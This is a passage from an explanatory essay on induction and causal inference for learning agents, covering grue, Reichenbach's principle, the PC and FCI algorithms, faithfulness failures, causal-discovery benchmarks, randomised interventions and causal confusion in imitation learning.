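This shows that a real pattern may fail to compress a particular record, as the A-B rule fails over 10,000 timesteps, but not that a bogus pattern can succeed. To make the data follow Q closely, someone has to arrange the other causes to produce Q, and then Q does have a cause. Otherwise, Q could save k bits only by a coincidence with a probability of at most 2^(−k). An agent can also keep both P and Q if each, when added to the other, saves more bits than are needed to describe it.

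He himself concludes that all patterns are real, because the world causes the whole of a data set and so some part of the world must cause each component of it. I don't think this follows. A bill of £10 is also £1,000 minus £990, but nobody charged £1,000. By his definition, "B fires at every prime-numbered timestep" is a component of B's record. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and B would fire at only about 78 of those timesteps. The remainder would mostly consist of corrections cancelling firings that never happened, and nothing on the grid needs to have produced those corrections.

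McAllister also objects that Ladyman and Ross's definition allows only one real pattern per data set. But in Suñé and Martínez's example, A, A1 and Q all meet that definition in the same data. On Suñé and Martínez's reading, a simpler pattern excludes another only if the simpler one determines the whole data set, and few patterns do that.

In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman now puts more weight on evidence from different sources. He points out that the Game of Life is misleading because gliders show up in only one kind of data, while real objects usually show up in several. Scientists universally accepted atoms only after unrelated methods had given the same figure for the number of atoms in a given amount of matter. McAllister mentions this kind of agreement and cites his earlier criticisms of it. Such agreement is useful to an agent whatever the metaphysics, because the agent can state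 one description once and use it to save bits on several kinds of observation.

McAllister's argument does refute the stronger claim that the data alone could sort all patterns into two fixed classes. The savings in bits depend on the language used to describe the data, which someone or something has to choose.

### Grue

Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that the same evidence can fit regularities that make conflicting predictions. He defined an object as "grue" if it is first examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

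The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the term is artificial, because whether a word needs a date in its definition depends on which words we start with. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

The same thing can happen in the sensor world. Suppose another team uses "lag" to mean 100 steps up to timestep 1,000,000 and 60 steps after that, and "gal" to mean the reverse. Their rule "B follows A after one lag, one time in ten" is as short as ours, and it saves the same 536 bits over the first million timesteps. In our language, their rule needs about 30 extra bits, 20 for the timestep when the delay changes and 10 for the second delay, so Solomonoff's prior gives it about a billionth of the weight of ours. Writing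 both rules in their language would reverse this preference, because ours would then be longer.

Past success can't decide between the two rules, because they have made exactly the same predictions so far. If we argue that delays have always stayed the same, the other team can reply that lags have too. This adds to the problem Hume found, because even if the agent assumes that the future will resemble the past, it still has to decide in what respect.

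Description length does limit the damage once the date has passed. If gliders continue as before, our rule would do nearly 70 bits better than theirs over the next 100,000 timesteps. That more than makes up for a 30-bit handicap, so the other team should change its mind. They could switch to a new rule with a later date, but no language can have short names for every possible date, because the weights of all its rules can't add up to more than 1. A bad choice of language can therefore do only limited harm, but this doesn't help an agent that has to act at timestep 1,000,001.

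Goodman's own answer was that we should prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have often used it to make successful predictions and have never used "grue" in this way. This describes what people do fairly accurately, but it makes good reasoning depend on the history of a language, which a newly built agent doesn't have. A scientist who introduces a new concept, such as a glider, also has to connect it to older concepts before it can benefit from their record.

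Others hold that some properties are more natural than others. W. V. Quine argued that induction works for kinds of things that really are similar, and that natural selection has given us a rough sense of which these are, since animals that grouped things badly tended to die. David Lewis held that the difference between natural and unnatural properties is a feature of the world itself. A light sensor for grue needs a clock, while one for green does not, and this does seem to be a real difference. But a grue speaker could insist that the green sensor switches from detecting grue to detecting bleen on the specified date. If natural properties exist, an agent still has to find out which they are, and its evidence will be more observations of the same kind.

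Formal learning theory studies which problems an agent can be sure of solving eventually, and it offers an answer that doesn't depend on the choice of words. Oliver Schulte asked how often an agent might have to change its mind. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or they are green up to some point in the sequence and blue from then on. An agent that predicts green until it sees a blue emerald will change its mind at most once. An agent that first predicts a switch at the fifth emerald may have to change its mind twice, once when the fifth is green and again if a later one is blue. Translating everything into "grue" and "bleen" doesn't change these counts.

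The result depends on which possibilities the agent takes seriously. If its starting list treated the fifth-emerald switch as the normal case and every other sequence as departing from it at some point, the switch would have the advantage instead. A more practical approach is to favour terms whose rules have survived tests on new data. This uses induction to choose the language for induction, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts induction altogether. But it gives a new agent a starting point, since its designers, or evolution, will already have chosen its sensors and first vocabulary to suit the kinds of regularity that have proved learnable so far. The agent can then replace terms that work badly, as the scientists in the sensor world would if they stopped listing pairs of firings and began to describe gliders.

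## Inferring causes from observation alone

A correlation that has survived the tests for chance and drift usually has several possible explanations. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach listed them in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Suppose two events A and B are positively correlated:

p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B).

According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, either A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. In the last case, C must make A and B each more likely, and it must screen A off from B:

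p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C).

The same equation must hold when C is absent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) uses Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and leading lady usually eat together, and one night in ten their food is tainted. Each falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The state of the food screens off one actor's illness from the other's, meaning that the two illnesses are independent once we know whether the food was tainted.

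When C and its absence both screen A off from B, the excess has an exact size:

p(A and B) − p(A)p(B) = p(C) × p(not C) × [p(A|C) − p(A|not C)] × [p(B|C) − p(B|not C)].

For the troupe this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 4.4%. A common cause therefore produces only a weak correlation if it is almost always present, almost always absent, or has little effect on one of the two events. The principle applies to the overall correlation, not to each instance. On a night when both actors are ill, there is a 12% chance that the food was fine.

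Philosophers have proposed counterexamples, including Sober's rising sea levels and bread prices, and entangled particles in quantum mechanics. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process succeeds 80% of the time, purely by chance, and always releases a pollutant when it produces its intended chemical. Starting the process causes both but doesn't screen them off from each other, because once it starts, they occur together 80% of the time instead of the 64% expected if they were independent. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. For an agent, a more common exception is a correlation created by selection, like the one among the university's students.

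The causal Markov condition extends the principle to a whole causal graph. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, define it in two equivalent ways. One is that each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. The other is that the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable. For the gas grill, this gives

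P(gas, igniter, flame, meat) = P(gas) × P(igniter) × P(flame | gas, igniter) × P(meat | flame).

If each variable has two values, the agent needs only 8 numbers to specify this distribution, compared with 15 for an arbitrary one. The condition can fail if the graph leaves out a common cause of two of its variables.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Suppose Y has a direct link to both X and Z, but X and Z have no direct link to each other. The arrows can form a chain, a fork or a collider.

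| Structure | X and Z | X and Z when Y is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: X → Y → Z or X ← Y ← Z | Correlated | Independent |
| Fork: X ← Y → Z | Correlated | Independent |
| Collider: X → Y ← Z | Independent | Correlated |

In a chain or a fork, X and Z are correlated only through Y, so holding Y constant removes the correlation. In a collider, X and Z start out unrelated, but knowing the value of Y, their common effect, makes each informative about the other.

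Suppose an agent watches a grill on many evenings. The gas is on half the time and, independently, the igniter works half the time. When the gas is on and the igniter works, the flame lights nine times in ten. Otherwise it never lights. On evenings without a flame, the gas is on 50% of the time if the igniter is broken but only 9% of the time if it works, because a grill that won't light despite a working igniter probably has no gas.

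A repairer who visits only grills that won't light would find a correlation of −0.41 between having gas and having a working igniter, though neither affects the other. Selecting on a consequence of the flame also produces a negative correlation, but a weaker one. If the meat cooks on 90% of evenings with a flame and on 20% of evenings without one, because the cook sometimes uses an oven, someone who hears only about evenings when the meat stayed raw will find this weaker correlation.

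Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, give the general rule, known as d-separation. A path between two variables is blocked, meaning it carries no correlation, if it contains a non-collider that the agent has fixed, or a collider when the agent has fixed neither it nor any of its effects. Two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked.

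### The PC algorithm on a gas grill

Colliders can mislead an agent, but they can also reveal the direction of causation, because they leave a different pattern of independences from chains and forks. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses this difference. Suppose the agent has records of the gas, igniter, flame and meat, but doesn't know how they are related. It proceeds as follows:

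1. **Connect everything.** The agent draws a line between every pair of variables, which makes six lines.
2. **Test each pair.** The gas and the igniter are independent, so the agent removes the line between them. The other five pairs are correlated. For example, the meat cooks on about 52% of evenings when the gas is on and 20% when it is off.
3. **Test again with other variables fixed.** On evenings with a flame, the meat cooks 90% of the time, whatever else the agent knows about the gas. On evenings without one, it cooks 20% of the time whether or not the gas is on. The agent removes the line between gas and meat, and removes the one between igniter and meat for the same reason. Fixing two variables at once removes nothing more.
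4. **Find the colliders.** Three lines remain, and all of them meet at the flame. The gas and the igniter were independent without fixing the flame, so the flame must be their common effect: gas → flame ← igniter.
5. **Work out the remaining directions.** If the last arrow ran from the meat to the flame, the flame would also be a collider between gas and meat, and those two would have been independent in step 2. They weren't, so the arrow runs from flame to meat.

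The agent has recovered the whole graph without touching the grill. To do so, it assumed that the graph has no loops and no missing common causes, that its test results were correct, and that every independence it found comes from the structure of the graph.

### What observation leaves undecided

The igniter made this possible. Without it, the agent would have only the gas, the flame and the meat, and would find that the gas and the meat are independent given the flame. That finding fits gas → flame → meat, gas ← flame → meat and gas ← flame ← meat equally well.

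These graphs form an equivalence class. By Bayes' theorem, the agent can write the same probabilities in three ways:

P(X) P(Y|X) P(Z|Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y) P(Z|Y) = P(Z) P(Y|Z) P(X|Y).

More observations would only help the agent estimate these probabilities more precisely. But if someone forced the flame low, only the meat would change under the first graph, both the meat and the gas level under the second, and only the gas level under the third. The agent would need an experiment or further assumptions to decide between the graphs.

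Two graphs belong to the same class if they have the same links and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly linked. If every variable is directly linked to every other, there are no such colliders, and every ordering of the variables remains possible. That leaves 6 graphs for three variables and about 3.6 million for ten.

### Allowing for hidden causes

PC can give badly wrong results when a common cause is missing from the records. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, describe this problem for a robot that moves coloured blocks on a table. The robot has to work out from image pixels which objects and properties to treat as variables. If it leaves out something that affects two of them, the omitted factor can act as a confounder in its model.

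The FCI (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm drops the assumption that the agent has measured every common cause. It uses independence tests as PC does, but the remaining links support weaker conclusions. An arrowhead at Y in a link between X and Y means only that Y doesn't cause X. A circle at an end means that the data don't determine which mark belongs there. A double-headed arrow shows a hidden common cause, as before, and also that neither variable causes the other.

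For the grill, FCI gives

gas ○→ flame ←○ igniter, and flame → meat.

The agent learns that the flame doesn't affect the gas, but not whether the gas affects the flame or something hidden affects both. It also learns that the flame affects the meat and that the two have no hidden common cause. If they had one, the flame would be a collider between that cause and the gas, so the gas and the meat would correlate across cases with the same flame. The agent's tests found no such correlation.

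FCI can determine very little from two variables. The scientists with sensors A and B would get A ○–○ B, which allows either sensor to affect the other or a hidden object to set off both. They know that A fires first, which rules out B → A, but they still can't tell whether there is a glider.

### When effects cancel

PC and FCI also assume faithfulness, meaning that two variables are independent only if the graph requires it. Robins and colleagues show how this can fail, using invented numbers for smoking (X), disease (Y) and a hidden common cause (Z). Each variable has a standard deviation of 1. A unit of X raises Y by 0.72, while a unit of Z raises X by 0.9 and lowers Y by 0.8. The correlation between X and Y is then

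0.72 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = 0.

Smoking has a strong effect on disease here, but an agent that sees only X and Y would conclude that it has none. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the effect strengths come from a smooth distribution. Robins and colleagues add that statisticians often rely on faithfulness without saying so, for instance when they drop a variable from a causal study because its regression coefficient is small.

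That defence doesn't work for systems that exist to cancel effects. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, studied control systems such as thermostats, cruise controls and the processes that keep a mammal's body temperature steady. In the simplest case he simulated, the controller changes its output at a rate proportional to its error:

rate of change of heating = k × (target − room temperature), and

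room temperature = heating + effect of the weather.

The simulated controller is labelled as a thermostat here, though it responds much faster than a real one. Kennaway kept the target fixed and let the disturbance, in this case the weather, vary smoothly at random.

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and room temperature | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Weather and room temperature | Yes | 0.043 |
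| Heating and weather | None | −0.999 |

The only strong correlation is between the heating and the weather, which have no direct link. The heating offsets the weather almost perfectly, so the room temperature hardly changes. Kennaway's run had a million timesteps, but they were so autocorrelated that they were equivalent to only about 1,900 independent observations. He estimated that any correlation below about 0.05 was indistinguishable from zero.

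PC would remove both real links and keep the false one. A longer record could make the result worse. The correlation of 0.043 between weather and room temperature is real, because about one part in 23 of the weather's variation still reaches the room. With somewhat more data, PC would keep that link. It would still find no correlation between heating and room temperature, so it would treat the weather as a collider and conclude that heating and room temperature both affect it.

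A thermostat's graph contains a loop, which PC doesn't allow. But Kennaway argues that extending such methods to loops won't help as long as they require faithfulness. A better controller leaves even less correlation between the weather and the room's temperature, so the cancellation isn't an accident of particular settings.

By the first equation, the *change* in heating has a correlation of −1 with room temperature, so an agent could find the link by taking precise readings much faster than the controller responds. With slower readings, it may lose this information completely. Kennaway gives the example of a capacitor, where the current is proportional to the voltage's rate of change. If the voltage varies at random and the agent samples too slowly, the current and voltage readings look like independent random numbers.

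### When effects nearly cancel

Near-cancellation is a wider problem than exact cancellation. If Z lowers Y by 0.79 instead of 0.8 in the smoking example, the correlation between X and Y is 0.009, and the agent would need about 47,000 observations for it to reach the usual significance threshold. If Z lowers Y by 0.799, the agent would need about 4.7 million. However many observations the agent has, a strong effect could be cancelled so closely that the agent would miss it.

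Robins and colleagues proved that when there may be hidden common causes, no sample size is large enough to make a statistical test reliable in every environment, even if the agent knows the order of events. Under faithfulness, a suitable test will eventually reach the right answer in any particular environment, or report "no conclusion", but the agent can't tell from the data how large a sample its own environment requires.

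How often this matters depends on how common near-cancellation is. Uhler and colleagues generated random linear systems with effect strengths drawn evenly between −1 and 1, then checked whether each had at least one real correlation, possibly with other variables fixed, that was weaker than a given threshold. The table below shows the results for systems of ten variables with about two neighbours each. The middle column gives roughly how many observations an agent would need for a correlation at the threshold to be significant.

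| Threshold | Observations | Systems with a smaller real correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | Nearly all |
| 0.01 | 38,000 | About 90% |
| 0.001 | 3.8 million | About 70% |

These figures make PC look worse than it is. Ten variables allow 11,520 tests, and a system counts as a failure if even one would mislead. PC runs only some of these tests, although counting only tests of direct links with few variables fixed lowered the figures only slightly. An agent should therefore expect some wrong links, but the rest of its graph may still be right. Making every direct effect strong helped in sparse graphs but hardly at all in dense ones, where many paths can offset one another.

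*A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects* responds to Robins and colleagues by changing the assumption. It assumes, roughly, that when three variables are all directly linked to one another, a strong direct effect can't leave only a very faint correlation. This makes a guarantee possible at a fixed sample size, but the method sometimes has to return "undecidable".

### What time order and noise can add

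If the agent knows the order of its variables and has measured every common cause, most of these difficulties disappear. It can test each variable against each earlier one while controlling for all the other earlier variables. Uhler and colleagues show that with three variables in a known order, each test depends on a single direct effect, so no other effect can cancel it. The order also gives the direction of each effect. But it doesn't rule out hidden causes. A barometer falls before a storm without causing it, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

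The shape of the noise can also show which variable is the cause. Suppose X is +1 or −1 by a coin flip, and Y is X plus another such flip. An agent that predicts Y from X is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, whatever X is. The best straight-line prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which is exactly right when Y is 2 or −2 but always off by 1 when Y is 0. The size of the error depends on the predictor only when the agent predicts X from Y, which shows that X is the cause.

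This fails if both sources of variation follow a bell curve, because the errors are then independent of the predictor in both directions. Suhr, Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability–Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery*, note that when noise adds to the effect of the causes, a linear relation with bell-curve noise is the main case in which the direction cannot be identified. An agent can generally identify the direction of a curved relation even with bell-curve noise. Where the direction can be identified, the agent can choose between graphs in the same equivalence class, provided the noise is additive and no common cause is missing.

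### Results on systems with known causes

To test these methods, researchers need systems whose causes they already know, and for a long time they mostly used simulations. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists the standard test networks. Three of the best known, which model lung disease, intensive care and car insurance, are purely synthetic.

Simulated data can accidentally reveal the causal order. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that the variance of simulated variables tends to grow along the causal order, because each variable adds its own noise to the variation from its causes. For example, if X has a variance of 1 and Y is X plus noise of variance 1, then Y has a variance of 2. A simple method that used this pattern performed as well as some admired algorithms. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled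 every variable to the same variance, those algorithms could no longer find the true graph or even its equivalence class. In real data, variance depends on the units, and switching from metres to millimetres multiplies it by a million.

In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two physical devices for a fairer test. One is a tunnel with a coloured light source, rotating polarisers and light sensors, and the other is a wind tunnel with fans and barometers. A computer can set most of the variables, so the researchers could check the causal graphs by experiment.

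GES, which searches for the graph that best fits the observations, found the strong, roughly linear effects of the light source on the sensors. So did UT-IGSP, which also uses data from interventions. Both did poorly on the nonlinear effects of the polarisers and the weak effects of some small extra lights. PCMCI+, which uses time order, did about as well as random guessing on the wind tunnel, even though it was designed for that kind of data.

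Newer methods have done better on the light tunnel, at least in their developers' own tests. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Additive Models with Optimization and Statistical Guarantees* (2025) reports that its method beat its competitors on a simplified eight-variable graph, with 200 to 800 observations. Suhr and colleagues, whose tests included data from the Causal Chambers, report that their method was fast and accurate on simulated and real-world benchmarks.

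Hidden causes are still hard to identify, even in this controlled setting. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) compared methods for tracing a disturbance in the light tunnel to its source. When the source was among the recorded variables, two existing methods scored 100% and 90%. When it was hidden, and the task was to find all the variables it directly affected, their scores fell by 50 and 21 points. The paper's own method stayed at about 87%.

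*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems and 13 real data sets, including data from both chambers. Of the simulated systems, 1,000 had randomly generated structures, and others were based on workplace processes or scientific formulas. Some of the methods were neural networks trained on large numbers of simulated systems. The table shows the average F1 scores of three of these networks when they used observations alone. F1 combines the share of reported arrows that are right with the share of true arrows that the method finds, and a perfect score is 1.

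| Method | Randomly generated systems | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The ranking reversed between the randomly generated systems and the real data. FoundCause had the best score of all 18 methods on the generated systems but did poorly on the real data, even though *FoundCause* (2026) describes it as designed to handle hidden common causes. One plausible explanation is that a network trained on simulations partly learns patterns specific to the simulators. Even so, *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results on the light tunnel after training only on simulated systems. The real-data scores are also uncertain, because they varied widely between data sets and, as Li and colleagues caution, nobody has independently verified all of the published graphs they used as answers.

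PC scored 0.31 on the randomly generated systems, barely above the 0.28 of a control that put the variables in a random order and used regression to choose the arrows. But the control's graphs needed about 218 corrections on average, compared with 115 for PC. The benchmark also required a definite graph from every method, which may put PC at a disadvantage because it is designed to leave some directions open. LiNGAM, which infers direction from the shape of the noise, scored only 0.21 on these systems, though its relative performance was best where effects were linear and additive, as it assumes.

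*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) used one of the chambers for a related task. It argues that a method that fails on such a simple device will probably fail in more complex settings, and that success on it doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. An agent should therefore treat the arrows from any of these methods as hypotheses to check. Collecting more observations of the same kind is unlikely to be enough. In Li and colleagues' tests on simulated systems of 30 variables, most of the improvement came between 100 and 1,000 observations, and scores levelled off beyond about 2,000.

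## Intervening, and when an agent's own actions count as experiments

An agent that suspects X affects Y can test this by setting X and watching Y. Suppose a hidden fair coin Z influences both X and Y, but neither affects the other. X and Y each match Z 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

If the agent only watches, it sees a strong correlation. When X is 1, Z is also 1 with probability 0.9, so

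P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

By the same reasoning, P(Y=1 | X=0) is 0.18. But if the agent forces X to be 1, the value of X no longer gives any information about the coin, which is still 1 half the time:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Forcing X to be 0 also gives 0.5. The calculation for intervening is the same as the one for watching, except that it weights each state of the coin by the overall probability of Z rather than the probability of Z given X.

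### What an intervention removes

Pearl's truncated factorisation adapts the product of factors in the causal Markov condition to predict what an intervention will do. The agent deletes the factor for the variable it sets, fixes that variable at its new value, and keeps all the other factors:

P(all other variables | do(X=x)) = the product of P(v | direct causes of v) for every variable v except X, with X = x.

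For the coin, the original product is P(Z) × P(X|Z) × P(Y|Z). The intervention removes P(X|Z), leaving P(Z) × P(Y|Z), which doesn't contain X. The rule assumes that setting X doesn't change any other mechanism.

If the agent can see Z, it may be able to predict the effect of the intervention from observations alone, using the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(X=x)) = the sum over z of P(Y | X=x, Z=z) × P(Z=z).

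But this works only if the record contains every combination of X and Z. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) describe a case where some combinations are missing. They put trained agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. The floor was always sand when the pill was on the left and grass when it was on the right. Agent A had trained only in mazes like these, while agent B had trained with all four combinations of floor and pill location.

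Both agents collected the pill, so watching them couldn't show whether they were following the pill or the floor. The adjustment formula couldn't distinguish these either, because it requires data on what an agent does when the floor is sand and the pill is on the right. Déletang and colleagues therefore moved the pill at random without changing the floor. An agent that followed only the floor would go left half the time, wherever the pill was. The two agents differed significantly in this test.

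### Woodward's four conditions

The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains why a free action isn't enough to establish causation. An experimenter might freely set a barometer's needle based on the atmospheric pressure, and the needle would still predict storms without causing them. An experimenter might also freely give patients a useless drug, and they might recover faster because they expect it to work.

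James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), replaced freedom with four conditions. Roughly, a process I is an intervention on X, for the purpose of testing whether X affects Y, if:

1. I causes X.
2. I takes full control of X, so X no longer depends on its other causes.
3. I affects Y only through X, if at all.
4. I is independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route other than through X.

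The barometer experiment breaks condition 4, because the experimenter's choice depends on the pressure. The drug trial breaks condition 3, because giving the drug affects recovery by a route other than the drug itself.

None of the conditions mentions people or choices, so a power cut could be an intervention if it met them. Because the conditions refer to causes, they can't define causation in terms of something simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this and argues the account can still be informative. An agent therefore needs some causal knowledge about its own actions before it can use them to learn about anything else.

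### Why randomising works

The statistician Ronald Fisher found a way to satisfy condition 4 without knowing the confounders. The experimenter sets X by tossing a coin or using another randomising device unconnected to the other causes of Y. This makes X independent of all those causes, including ones nobody has thought of. In the example, X would carry no information about Z, and half the time Y would be 1, whatever the value of X.

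Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, use a drug example to illustrate the benefit of intervening. Physicians might prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients, who are better nourished and would have recovered without it. The drug would then look more effective in the records than it is. If a coin flip determines who gets the drug, the treated and untreated groups will have similar shares of wealthy patients, even if nobody records wealth.

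The two groups match only on average, and luck may unbalance any one experiment. With 50 trials at each value of X, the difference between the two rates of Y would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. That standard deviation is much smaller than the difference of 0.64 that the agent saw by watching, and it shrinks with more trials.

Randomisation doesn't guarantee condition 3, though. Even if a coin flip decides which patients get a drug, those who know they received it may recover faster because they expect to. Medical trials therefore usually give the other patients a dummy pill and don't tell anyone which pill they have.

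### When an action isn't an experiment

*Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (Yu and Inamura, 2026) models each action that a robot takes as an intervention, do(action). This is convenient but not always right. Suppose Z is whether a machine has a worn bearing, X is whether a maintenance robot oils the machine, and Y is whether the machine breaks down. A worn bearing makes a noise, and the robot usually oils noisy machines. With the same probabilities as in the coin example, 82% of the machines it oils will break down, compared with 18% of the rest. Although the robot chose each of these actions, it would wrongly conclude that oiling causes breakdowns if it treated them as interventions.

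If the noise always reveals the worn bearing and the robot records the noise, it can compare oiled and unoiled machines that were equally noisy. Both kinds exist because the robot's policy departs from the usual rule 10% of the time. If it oiled every noisy machine and no quiet ones, it would have no such machines to compare and would need to leave some noisy ones unoiled at random.

An agent can treat its action as an experiment if, after it adjusts for what it has recorded, nothing else that influenced the action is related to the outcome. A person acting on a hunch often can't meet this standard, but a software agent that chooses using only logged inputs and its own random numbers can, provided it adjusts for those inputs.

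### The casino

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl use an imaginary casino to show that a hidden influence on choice can also be useful. The casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Which one a player is inclined to use depends on whether the player is drunk and whether the lights are blinking, although the player doesn't know this. Each condition is true half the time, independently of the other. The machines can detect both conditions and adjust their payouts accordingly. The table shows the chance of winning, with a star for the machine the player would naturally choose.

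| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 10%* | 50% | 40% | 20%* |
| M2 | 50% | 10%* | 20%* | 40% |

People who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, and to check this, inspectors pay random players to use a randomly chosen machine. Both machines pay out exactly 30% of the time in this trial, so the casino passes.

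Neither set of results gives any reason to prefer one machine, but together they do. Half of all players are inclined towards M1 and half towards M2. In the randomised trial, M2 pays 30% on average across both groups. The casino's ordinary players show that it pays 15% to those who are inclined towards it. If w is the rate for those inclined towards M1, then

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × w,

which gives w = 0.45. The same calculation for M1 gives the same answer, so every player should use the machine they don't feel like using. They would then win 45% of the time. A player who could see exactly how drunkenness and the lights affected the payouts would do no better.

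The researchers tried several standard algorithms for this kind of repeated choice. These algorithms estimate each machine's average payout as they play. None did better than a coin flip, so a player using them wins about 150 fewer times per 1,000 plays than one using the best rule.

Their alternative is to choose the action with the best expected result given what the player was about to do. With more than two machines, the simple calculation above no longer works, because a randomised trial averages over several groups with unknown rates. The agent can instead stop before acting, note its inclination, and then choose at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes their algorithm, which keeps a separate estimate for each combination of inclination and action. The algorithm estimates the payouts for following an inclination from records of ordinary play, and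 learns the payouts for going against it by experiment.

The inspectors' trial correctly measured the average effect of assigning a machine at random, so I don't think the casino shows that randomised trials are unreliable. But a player needs to know what will happen given their own inclination. Once the player records that inclination, it becomes another observation that helps predict the payout. An agent subject to influences it can't see should therefore record what it was about to do as well as what it did.

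### Causal confusion in imitation

An agent that learns by copying an expert does not choose the actions in its training data. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that giving such an agent more information can make it perform worse. In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An agent that sees only the road has to learn to brake for pedestrians, but one that also sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on.

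Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames in every 200. A rule that repeats the previous action is wrong only when braking starts or stops, so it is right in 99% of frames. But a car that follows this rule will never start to brake. Testing on more recordings of the same driver wouldn't reveal the fault, because the light still predicts that driver's actions very accurately.

De Haan and his co-authors addressed this problem by training a policy that could work with any subset of the inputs. The agent then found the right subset either by trying out policies in the environment or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. Both methods provide evidence about situations that rarely arise when the expert drives.

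Later work examines when imitation is safe and what makes it fail. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a graphical condition for when an agent can match an expert's performance by copying recorded actions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) studies how agents learn to predict their environment from recordings of several experts acting together. Agents can learn misleading correlations from such recordings. For example, a car might learn to accelerate when the car beside it moves, even though the real reason to go is a green light. The experts' hidden intentions also affect what they do, and may be correlated with what happens next.

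Ghosh and colleagues made the experts act at random in a fraction σ of cases. Across three coordination tasks, the causal graphs recovered from the recordings became more accurate as σ increased. Prediction errors against adversarial policies fell by up to a factor of about 100.

They also trained 1,240 models and found that those with better causal graphs made better predictions in new conditions. But the correlation disappeared among models with the same σ. σ, the amount of random action, was a confounder because raising it improved both the graph and the predictions. A model without a graph did just as well on the same data. A graph did help when agents could see only part of the environment or faced a new layout, but a wrong graph was worse than none. These results suggest that varied actions matter more than an explicit causal graph, at least in these small tasks.

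### When a model treats its own output as evidence

A related mistake can arise after training, when a model starts to act. *Shaking the Foundations* (2021), by Pedro Ortega and his co-authors, describes it in sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it.

Suppose an expert sees the hidden coin Z and reports it several times, each time with 90% accuracy. A model learns to predict the expert's reports. If it reads a real report of 1, it should assign 90% probability to Z being 1. Now the model has to write the reports itself, without seeing the coin. Its first report is a guess. If it treats that guess as the expert's report, it will assign 90% probability to the guess being right and will repeat it with probability 0.82. After two matching reports, it will assign 99% probability to the guess, even though it has learned nothing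 about the coin and will be wrong half the time.

To work out correctly what its history implies about Z, the model should use the truncated factorisation, which keeps the factors for what it observed and drops the factors for its own actions. Its confidence then stays at 50% until the environment provides evidence. For example, if the model opens a box, it can learn about Z from the contents but not from having chosen that box.

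Training on expert transcripts alone won't teach a model that its own actions aren't evidence, because every action in those transcripts carries information about what the expert knew. Ortega and his co-authors proposed letting the model act during training while the expert says what it would have done at each point. The model then sees histories that contain its own uninformed actions and learns not to treat them as evidence. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own actions, should also help, because unjustified confidence leads to worse results.

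This is consistent with the casino example, where an agent should treat its own inclination as evidence. Drink and blinking lights affected the gambler's inclination, so it is evidence about them, whereas the model's guess is not evidence about the coin because the coin had no influence on it.

### Interventions that only nudge

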